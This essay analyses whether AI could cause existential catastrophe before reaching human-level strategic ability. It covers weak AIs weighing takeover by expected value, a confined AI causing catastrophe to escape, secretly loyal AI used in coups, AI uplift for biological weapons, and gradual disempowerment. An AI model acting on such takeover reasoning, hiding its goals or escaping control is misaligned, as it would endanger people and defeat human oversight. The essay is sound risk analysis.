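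According to Sotala, the level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on the defences against it. An AI's skill in biological warfare, for example, matters less in a world that is good at detecting and treating new diseases. The level doesn't have to be superhuman. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. An AI in that position could do the same, but people would have to put it there. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), public statements by nuclear-armed states show a shared preference for keeping AI outside launch authority.

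Causing a catastrophe is also much easier than causing extinction. Sotala's major strategic advantage requires only the ability to kill ten million people, about one in 800. To kill everybody else, an AI would have to reach people who knew about the attack and were hiding, shutting down networks or fighting back, so much of the contest argument would apply again. An exception is a weapon that spreads by itself before anyone notices it, such as an engineered disease. An agent might need hardly any strategy after releasing it.

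Few agents would have a good reason to do this. An AI that killed everyone before machines could run power stations and repair computers would soon stop working. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) gives a related example. Somebody might be glad to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if the only way to get it is to destroy it with bombs, they would end up with a nuclear wasteland. Most goals that make power attractive would be hard to achieve there.

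That leaves agents that want the destruction itself, agents whose goals require nothing afterwards, and agents that miscalculate. Miscalculation seems the most relevant to the lower bound because poor strategists are especially prone to it. For example, an agent might threaten to release a disease, misjudge how a government will respond, and carry out the threat. Turchin and Denkenberger also include a confined AI that causes a catastrophe in order to escape. Cases like these make the strict reading false, because an AI with one terrible ability and bad judgement has some real chance of killing everyone. They count less against the weak reading, because they require an extreme weapon, access to it, and either an unusual motive or a very large mistake.

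### When an agent with poor odds would try

How often weak agents would attempt a takeover depends on their incentives. Carlsmith's framework begins by requiring that an agent can make plans and stick to them, and that the plans it considers include takeover. The agent must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take a year.

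An agent that meets these conditions still has to prefer takeover to its other options. In a later essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith compares such an agent to an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to flee the country and take on a new identity. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears failure.

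Carlsmith assumes that an AI would weigh such things up roughly as expected values. Let p be its chance of success, V the value it places on succeeding (after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the things it would have to do), F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best alternative to takeover. The agent should try if

pV + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently, p > (B − F) / (V − F).

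Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If its best alternative is worth 60, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%, but if the alternative is worth 5, it needs only a chance above 5%. If failure is instead worth −100, an agent whose alternative is worth 5 needs a chance above 52.5%.

As Carlsmith points out, the classic argument for AI risk avoids most of this by assuming an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. With p close to 1, the fear of failure hardly matters. The AI's inhibitions don't matter much either, because an AI with an aversion to killing, say, can choose a method that doesn't involve it. An agent below strategic parity has fewer routes to power. If hacking is its only great strength, an aversion to breaking into computers might rule them all out.

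An agent with a 5% chance of taking over today and a 30% chance next year should normally wait. That would favour the lower bound, because the agent might be a competent strategist by then. But Sotala explains that an agent's chances may get worse if it waits, because another AI could strike first or its developers may be about to replace it. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AI systems that have bad goals and are not yet very capable. Each system suspects that some rival is stronger and attacks despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

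People could make such attacks less attractive by offering AI systems something better. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with unusual goals could sell its labour and build wealth lawfully, whereas a violent takeover would use up resources and be risky. Others could discover the plan early, catch the AI trying to recruit humans or other AI systems, or win the war. Another commenter expects AI systems to place almost no value on anything people could offer, because the systems' goals will have so little in common with human ones. That commenter also predicts that attempts to steer an AI towards harmless plans will produce plans that look harmless but give the AI an advantage.

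Barnett and the other commenter disagree mainly about B, and the disagreement matters most for weak agents. A modest alternative would be enough to dissuade an AI with a 5% chance of winning from attempting a takeover, while even a generous one may not dissuade an AI that is almost certain to win.

All of this assumes that the agent knows its odds of success. Carlsmith assumes that the AI's estimates are at least decently calibrated, which is reasonable for a superintelligence but doubtful for an agent below strategic parity. Predicting how people will respond is a large part of strategy, and an agent that does it badly will also misjudge its odds. Some weak agents would miss good opportunities, and others would attempt hopeless takeovers.

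### Failed attempts as warnings

A defender of the lower bound can argue that those hopeless attempts would make people safer. If weak agents try first and fail, people will learn that the danger is real and improve their defences before strategically capable agents arrive.

How much this helps depends on what people learn from failed attempts. Suppose each attempt by a weak agent has a 2% chance of success. If people learn nothing, 35 attempts give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. If each failure teaches people enough to halve the next agent's chance, the chance that any attempt succeeds never goes much above 4%, however many there are.

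The commenter on Lee's post who expected AI to outpace people in every domain thought a botched takeover by an early AI might alert people enough to prevent a second one, but he considered this moderately unlikely. One reason for doubt is that a feeble attempt may look like a malfunction or an ordinary crime, and the company involved may fix the security hole without asking why its AI used it. Desperate agents could also attack at nearly the same time, leaving people no time to learn from one attack before the next. But poor strategists are the most likely to leave clear evidence of their aims.

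A failed attempt can also make the next one easier. Sotala worries that a catastrophe short of extinction could contribute to "global turbulence", in which institutions are strained and people find it harder to coordinate and plan for the long term. Another out-of-control AI could then do more damage than it otherwise would have. If the first attempt had a 2% chance of success and each failure doubled the next agent's chance, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded would be 51%.

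The agent that finally succeeded might well be at least human-level at strategy, in which case the takeover would still come after parity. But if a government had lost its capital city or power grid in an earlier, failed attack, it might be unable to prevent the later takeover. The point of no return would then have been the failed attack.

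## Catastrophes in which people supply the strategy

People could outwit an AI's human opponents for it, although the argument that an AI takeover is a contest assumes that the AI has to do this by itself. Human groups already plan wars, coups and terrorist attacks, and the most capable of them have all the strategic ability that the lower bound requires of an AI. A group that wanted to cause a catastrophe might need AI only for skills it lacked, such as designing a weapon, or for jobs that people might refuse to do. If AI could help in these ways while it was still a poor strategist, an existential catastrophe could come before strategic parity.

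### Moving the strategist outside the machine

In Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips outmanoeuvres humanity and turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. A critic of Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI has rewritten the example so that a person supplies the strategy. This AI is superb at carrying out complex tasks but cannot make robust long-term plans or understand its own situation. A person who wants power writes its plans step by step, steers it through the moments that call for strategic judgement, hides the operation from the authorities and uses the system on a larger and larger scale. Humanity still ends up extinct or permanently powerless, except perhaps for the person in charge.

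People already supply the strategy for some real weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was sophisticated and destructive but had no goals of its own. Its makers did the years of planning and intelligence work behind the attack. The critic imagines an intelligence agency using AI similarly, but with a system that is extraordinarily skilled at social manipulation and strategic analysis as well as hacking. Those skills are part of what Weinstein-Raun means by strategic capacity, so the agency would get some of its strategy from the AI.

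The rewritten example also assumes that the plan would work. It shows that the strategist and the tool can be separate, but no human strategist has conquered the world with the tools available so far. The critic doesn't say how powerful the tool would need to be.

Counting the person and the AI together as one strategic agent would make the example fit the rule and so preserve the lower bound, but any capable company whose managers plan with the help of AI would then also count as a strategically human-level AI agent. Strategic parity would already have arrived, and the forecast of danger "soon after" would have to start from that date. Carlsmith avoids this problem by counting companies and nations as human as long as people are a central part of them.

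The critic's own answer is that a person with an AI tool differs from an autonomous AI in how others could prevent or detect the catastrophe and in how large the operation could grow. Each difference affects Weinstein-Raun's claim differently.

Preventing misuse is a job for the police, the courts and the companies that control access to AI, while preventing an AI from having bad goals of its own is largely a technical problem. This difference is a good reason for governments to treat the two separately, but it has no bearing on which danger comes first, and therefore none on the lower bound.

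A plot may be easier to detect when a human is in charge, because the human has to give orders and move money, and both leave traces. That would make this kind of catastrophe, which can happen before parity, easier to stop, and so it supports the weak reading, on which nearly all the risk comes after parity. But the advantage would shrink if AI replaced the employees who might otherwise notice the plot and tell someone.

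The limit on growth is the strongest support for Weinstein-Raun's position. One person can direct only so many AI systems, and ruling the world is a very large operation. Someone could get around the limit by having AI systems manage other AI systems, but that would hand over the delegation and planning that make up much of strategic capacity. The limit matters far less for an engineered disease, which spreads without further direction.

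Weinstein-Raun knew of the danger from misuse before writing the post. Five months earlier, *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) offered small payments for the best evidence for and against 21 beliefs of Palisade Research, an organisation that works on risks from AI. One of the beliefs is that the greatest dangers come from human-level agents, but that weaker AI might also help people cause catastrophes, particularly with biological weapons. The list gives the organisation's views, not necessarily Weinstein-Raun's, and it calls these outcomes catastrophic, not existential. The two documents are consistent only if misuse of weaker AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, or if the lower bound applies only to the "risks from AI agents" that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* names as its subject.

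### Biological weapons

For now, the danger of AI in biology comes from people using it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

Successful biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says this is because most people don't want to be terrorists. The few who do seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will close this gap by giving intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people.

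The size of this risk depends heavily on how much AI helps, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose one person in ten million would like to kill as many people as possible, which is 800 people worldwide, and one person in 100,000 can make a suitable weapon. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008, so there is probably no such person. If AI enabled one person in a thousand to make such a weapon, the expected number would rise to 0.8. If AI instead made people only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would rise to 0.011.

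*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers let 153 people with little or no laboratory experience use a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

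Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is far from statistically significant. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

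The main result is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in two months, but it is not good evidence against a smaller effect.

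It also surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. One of the trial's senior authors explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI began beating biologists on written tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On computer-based tasks, novices do benefit a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

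A common explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also frequently gave wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with them, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Novices may keep struggling even as AI improves if practical skill was the main barrier. But if bad advice was much of the problem, better models would remove it, and today's models are far better than those of mid-2025.

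The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. But someone planning a real attack might have longer than eight weeks and might be better at getting useful answers from AI.

Trials like this one are also slow, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running. The METR post argues that companies can tolerate the wait if they can tighten a model's safeguards later, but not if they can't reverse the release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the company cannot take back.

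Novices are probably not the greatest concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool their skills and equipment to use it. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. Governments may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's. The METR post also calls for trials of how much AI helps expert teams with new designs, and warns that these will be much harder to run than trials with novices.

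Anthropic uses two thresholds that roughly match this distinction. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with existing chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons, and in particular whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

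Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reached the same verdict, with some uncertainty about CB-2. The two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable is for general use. In November, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic acknowledges on the model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that people could misuse its skills in biology to create dangerous weapons. The company's most powerful models are no longer the only ones to cross the lower threshold, since Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

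Crossing either threshold would not by itself refute the lower bound, because both concern weapons that could kill many people, but not necessarily end civilisation. But CB-2 does not require the model to be able to build coalitions or adapt a plan over several years. A model could cross it while remaining far worse than human groups at strategy, and the well-funded team would supply the strategy.

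### Replacing the people who could refuse

People could also use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems and robots did the same jobs and obeyed one person, that limit would disappear.

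Forethought describes how this might happen even if no one plans a coup at first. During a crisis with a rival country, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

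Leaders could also hide the loyalty of their AI systems. For example, the head of an AI company might order its AI workers to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would eventually control military equipment. Few people would need to know, because AI systems would be doing the work of the engineers who might have exposed the plot. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them.

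A small group might also keep the best AI for itself. It could use the AI to design weapons, find legal weaknesses in a constitution or hack into the army's existing robots. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

How far this counts against the lower bound depends on how much strategic ability the AI needs. Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power, including strategic planning. Companies might run millions of copies of such a system, each thinking much faster than a person. AI like that would probably be at or beyond strategic parity, so in the full form of the scenario, the danger would follow parity.

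An ambitious president could use AI to seize power even if the AI were much worse than humans at strategy, because the president could supply the political judgement. A robot soldier can guard a parliament building without understanding politics, and an AI can read citizens' messages for signs of dissent without planning years ahead. The machines would need only to obey and to be competent enough to do the jobs of the people who would have refused to take part.

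Senior jobs are harder to fill this way, because an AI that replaced a general or a senior minister would need much of that person's strategic capacity. These are close to the jobs Weinstein-Raun is most afraid of giving to AI. So a president who still needed human generals would have to keep them loyal, but would need the loyalty of far fewer people than before. Rulers have often kept a small group of supporters loyal by paying them well.

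The need for robots to do physical work may also delay a coup of this kind. Forethought acknowledges that robotics must advance significantly before robots can match people at every task. AI may therefore reach parity with people in strategy before robots can replace infantry. But surveillance and office work don't require robots, so even before robot armies exist, AI could greatly strengthen a government with a human army.

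Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. For instance, it recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. It is less certain that governments would adopt such rules during an arms race.

### Whether people could recover

The main defense of the lower bound is that these events would be terrible but recoverable. Humanity has lived through plagues, world wars and brutal dictatorships, and later generations have rebuilt. If humanity could also recover from misuse of AI, then misuse before parity would cause global catastrophes but not existential ones.

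The reply is fairly strong for biological weapons. Even a disease that killed 99.9% of the world's population would leave about eight million people alive. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach people who live in remote places or have isolated themselves. Governments and most terrorists also want some people to survive, if only their own supporters, so those with the most resources usually have the least reason to try to cause extinction.

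Still, survivors might not rebuild. Ord's list of existential catastrophes includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and nobody knows how many people, or which skills and institutions, a recovery would need. Smallpox contributed to the Aztecs' permanent loss of power. It killed an estimated five to eight million of them in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer. But European colonisation helped make that loss permanent, and after a worldwide pandemic there might be no comparable outside power to take over.

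This leaves some chance that a small, well-equipped group with an extreme motive could use weaker AI to end civilisation. If the lower bound covers all risks from AI, even a small chance makes the strict reading false. The weak reading still holds if such groups are as rare as they seem and strategic parity comes soon. The timing matters because even a low yearly risk adds up over a long wait.

For seizures of power, the reply depends on why dictatorships have ended. Dictators die, their allies betray them, their subjects rebel or go on strike, and foreign armies defeat them. AI could make each of these less of a threat to the regime. Forethought argues that a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems and could make strikes ineffective by having AI do the work. AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. If very rapid AI progress gave one country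 an extreme advantage over all others, whoever seized power there might also come to control the rest of the world. Such a regime would be the permanent dictatorship on Ord's list, and so an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

But permanent rule requires much more of AI than a coup does. AI systems that kept a regime going for centuries would have to spot plots, manage crises and adapt to changes that the original ruler never imagined, all without human help. AI that was bad at this strategic work would make mistakes that opponents could exploit. Dominating every other country would be harder still, especially if some of them had similar AI. The country-wide coup that Forethought describes might therefore be possible well before parity, but a permanent world dictatorship probably would not be.

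The point of no return could come with the coup, which is a problem for Weinstein-Raun's claim. Suppose a president uses obedient but unimaginative AI to seize power in the country that leads in AI. The president then decides what AI the country builds next and whom it obeys, and few people inside the country can object. If other countries are too far behind to catch up, nobody may be able to stop the president from building the strategically capable AI that makes the regime permanent a few years later. Humanity would have passed the point of no return before AI reached strategic parity, even though making the regime permanent took AI beyond parity.

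The president might not keep power either. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

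## Losing control without any strategist

Humanity might lose control of its future even if no person or AI tries to seize power. Companies, governments and voters could each make decisions that seem sensible at the time, and end up in a world that people no longer run and cannot take back. The contest argument, that an AI that is bad at strategy would lose to humans, doesn't apply here because there is no contest.

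### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is less visible but may matter more: institutions cannot work without people. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a government needs taxpayers and officials. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers alive to spread them.

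AI could end this dependence. It is cheap to copy and works without rest, so a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI might also do the new tasks. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so human skills could fade before AI can do those jobs.

People might benefit in the early stages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before the automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

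### One state from start to finish

A hypothetical democracy shows how this could happen. At first, it gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's work. A school programme that costs 1 unit and raises workers' output by 2% brings in another 1.6 units, so even a finance minister who cares nothing for the pupils has a reason to fund it. Later, AI does most of the work. Total revenue has doubled to 200 units, but only 10 of them come from workers, and the same programme brings in 0.2 units. The state can afford better schools than before, but the programme now brings in less than it costs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to attend to their citizens.

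Meanwhile the ministries buy AI to process claims and draft regulations, because it saves money and rival countries are doing the same. The police and the army follow, and each officer or soldier they replace is one fewer person who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance lets the state stop protests before they start. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because officials can justify each purchase by lower crime or lower costs.

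Elections continue, but ministers increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The law becomes too complicated for citizens to follow without AI. When voters demand that a decision be reviewed, the reviewers need AI to understand it.

By now most citizens live on payments that the state funds by taxing AI companies. This solves the problem of income, but people now rely on the state to fix the economy just as the state stops needing them and loses its own reasons to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The companies also have more money than ever for lobbying.

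In the milder ending, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have no real say. This is still an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot keep the land, energy and food they need, because AI-run industries can outbid them.

### Would everybody lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the most detailed criticism. The critic accepts that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own companies and land, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. A few people might end up owning nearly everything, but that would concentrate power among humans rather than take it from humanity as a whole. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought that this concentration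 of power and takeover by plainly misaligned AI were both more likely than gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on enforcement by the state, which is one of the institutions in doubt. The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but people who can work can earn more if they lose their savings, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry.

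The critic also doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time to make a deal. Kulveit replies that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much is collected or how it is spent. Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and their successors gave way knowing what might happen if they didn't. The example shows that people can keep an office after it has lost its power, but it is poor evidence that they would fail to notice or resist the loss.

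One of Kulveit's co-authors has a better answer. Leaders might foresee the loss of control and accept it. A leader might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, even if the AI could do as it liked afterwards. Once some leaders had made that bargain, others might have to do the same to compete.

The critic guesses that everybody losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In the strongest case the critic could construct for the paper, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers in this scenario prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and they treat warnings as attacks on their own side. The critic found the scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

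Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out strikes, political movements and open conflict, although people have often resisted technologies that threatened them. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, so the upheaval could begin before AI can do it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that lobbying, surveillance and automated police would weaken it. But that argument is strongest late in the process, because human workers and soldiers can refuse to cooperate while the state still needs them.

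Matthew Barnett objects on the basis of values in a comment on Kulveit's EA Forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, comparing humanity's peaceful decline to that of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. His objection affects whether the outcome would be a catastrophe, but not when it could happen.

### How good the AI would have to be

Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, including decision-making. An AI that could run companies and ministries as well as capable people would already be strategically human-level, so the full process could not finish before AI reached that level. Others who expect a similar process also place it late. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AGI "after it's developed" and die out as a result.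 *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise describes the process as happening while AI becomes AGI and then superintelligence.

Organisations could hand some decisions to AI before it matches humans at strategy, because it is cheaper. They might choose an AI manager that makes slightly worse decisions than a human one if it costs a hundredth as much. But where strategy matters, as in war or a fight for market share, organisations that hand strategy to an inferior AI should lose to those that don't. The exceptions would be organisations with no close rivals, such as a tax office.

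Before parity, then, AI might replace most clerks, soldiers and taxpayers while capable people still held the top jobs. Those people could reverse the process. For example, a government that had automated its tax office could rehire and retrain staff, though it might take years. But the people in charge might not want to reverse it, because they gain from the change, and everyone else would have less and less power to make them. The point of no return could therefore come before parity, as in Kokotajlo's earlier example of an economy so profitable that nobody can slow it down. Even so, some humans would probably still be in charge until parity.

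Thousands of specialised AI systems, none of them a strategist, might together do a ministry's work. If they acted as one agent and did the work as well as the ministry, they would have reached strategic parity. A market of competing AI companies is harder to count as a single agent. If such a market escaped human control before parity, that would refute the lower bound for AI in general, but not a narrower claim about agents.

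### Smaller harms that add up

In gradual disempowerment, institutions keep working without people, but they could also stop working. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or cripples humanity, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

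Kasirzadeh explains the build-up by the connections between systems. A fault in one spreads to others that rely on it, and the effects can feed back and grow. As damage accumulates, society loses its ability to correct itself. Past some threshold, a disturbance society would once have absorbed brings down the whole network.

A simple model shows how moderate damage to a society's resilience can greatly raise its risk of collapse. Suppose one serious shock arrives each year, shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and society collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, R. The yearly chance of collapse is then e^(−R), which is 0.03% when R is 8 and 1.8% when R is 4. Halving resilience from 8 to 4 therefore makes collapse about 55 times as likely, although the shocks are no worse. Eight separate harms that each removed 8% of the remaining resilience would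 roughly halve it.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into important networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Whoever orchestrates the cyberattack need not intend the collapse, or be able to cause it without the earlier damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

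Hardly any of this requires AI that is good at strategy, so it could all happen before parity. The weakest claim is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains why a collapse might be worldwide, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The world also recovered from the pandemic. Accumulated harm may matter more by making other dangers worse, including a later takeover by a capable AI.

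### AI that people cannot stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, try to define dangerous AI without reference to human-level intelligence. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would have two results:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
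- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all its members suddenly agreed to try.

Prepotent AI could be one agent, a simple tool or many programs that nobody designed to work together. Critch and Krueger argue that people might not survive it even if it had no hostile aim, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and food, while machines can already work on Mars.

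They suggest three abilities that might make AI prepotent. One is enough social skill to persuade nations to give up their resources, but that would be a large part of strategic capacity. Another is the ability to outperform all the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals together. An AI that could do this could probably build a strategist, so parity might come first, as with Bostrom's self-improving AI.

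The remaining ability, very fast replication, is the best candidate for a danger that comes before parity. A virus can kill a person without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI that copied itself and used up resources fast enough could likewise overwhelm people without outwitting them in general. For now, though, software can copy itself only onto computers that people build, power and repair. People could shut those computers down, although this would do enormous damage. A replicating AI would be much harder to stop if machines ran the mines, factories and power stations, but an economy that automated may well already contain strategically human-level AI.

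AI could also become prepotent without improving. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which a war between humans destroys so much that people can no longer control a system they could have controlled before. Whether this refutes the lower bound depends on which humans AI is compared with. It does if the standard is today's human groups, because the danger then comes before parity. But if the standard is the weakened groups that survive the war, AI might have reached parity without improving.

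Gradual disempowerment might never meet the definition of prepotence, because for most of the process people could stop it if they all agreed. Critch and Krueger recognise that humanity could die out despite having the power to save itself at every stage, but they do not pursue the possibility. Whether people could realistically agree in time affects when the point of no return occurs.

### Damaged public reasoning

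People may find it harder to agree if AI makes them worse at reasoning together. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo imagines news feeds that select stories to change readers' minds, chatbots trained to promote an ideology, and AI coaches that listen to a conversation and suggest what to say next. Such tools could learn from millions of conversations at once, which no human propagandist can do. Kokotajlo thinks they could become powerful well before AGI, since persuasion does not require every other human ability.

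People might do the most damage by using the tools on themselves. Someone could use one to become more committed to an ideology they already hold. Kokotajlo expected this to lead to fewer and stronger ideologies. One reader pointed out that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would also make reasonable debate more difficult.

The essay's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?". The same reader asked why Kokotajlo called this an AI takeover, since the tools would mostly help some humans gain power over others. Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle was a mistake, and thought it probably referred to his idea that the point of no return matters more than the takeover itself. He still thought an ideology that used AI to entrench itself and conquer the world could count as an odd sort of AI takeover.

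The link to the point of no return is the more useful part. To prevent a takeover, people must start early enough to agree on the quickest measure that would work and put it into effect. That deadline falls after parity only if the response takes less time than the gap between parity and takeover. Suppose parity comes in 2032 and a takeover would follow in 2036. If a response takes three years, people can wait until 2033. If poor public reasoning stretches the response to six years, they have to start by 2030, two years before parity, even though the AI is no better at strategy.

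The two halves of Weinstein-Raun's claim are therefore in tension. The sooner takeover follows parity, the more likely it is that the last chance to prevent it comes before parity. If L were one year and r were three, the point of no return would come two years before parity, even with healthy public debate. Emergency measures such as shutting down data centres would shorten r, but governments would have to agree to use them.

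Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected a modest decline, so it is weak evidence that persuasion tools alone could make r several years longer, though it is better evidence that r is not fixed.

### Wars that nobody chose

Military competition could also cause humans to lose control of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defence may fall behind those that give AI more power, and Jedlička notes that the United States and China both treat AI as a source of military strength. If two rival forces let AI systems respond to each other, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before any commander understood what was happening. Critch and Krueger compare this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That crash arose from competing firms' use of trading programs, but exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, while a missile strike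 cannot be undone.

An AI system could help start a nuclear war without any strategic ability, and poor judgement would make this more likely. Keeping AI out of launch authority, as nuclear-armed states say they prefer, would not remove the danger, because a leader with a few minutes to decide might have little information besides an AI system's warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false, whereas an automated system might have passed it on as real.

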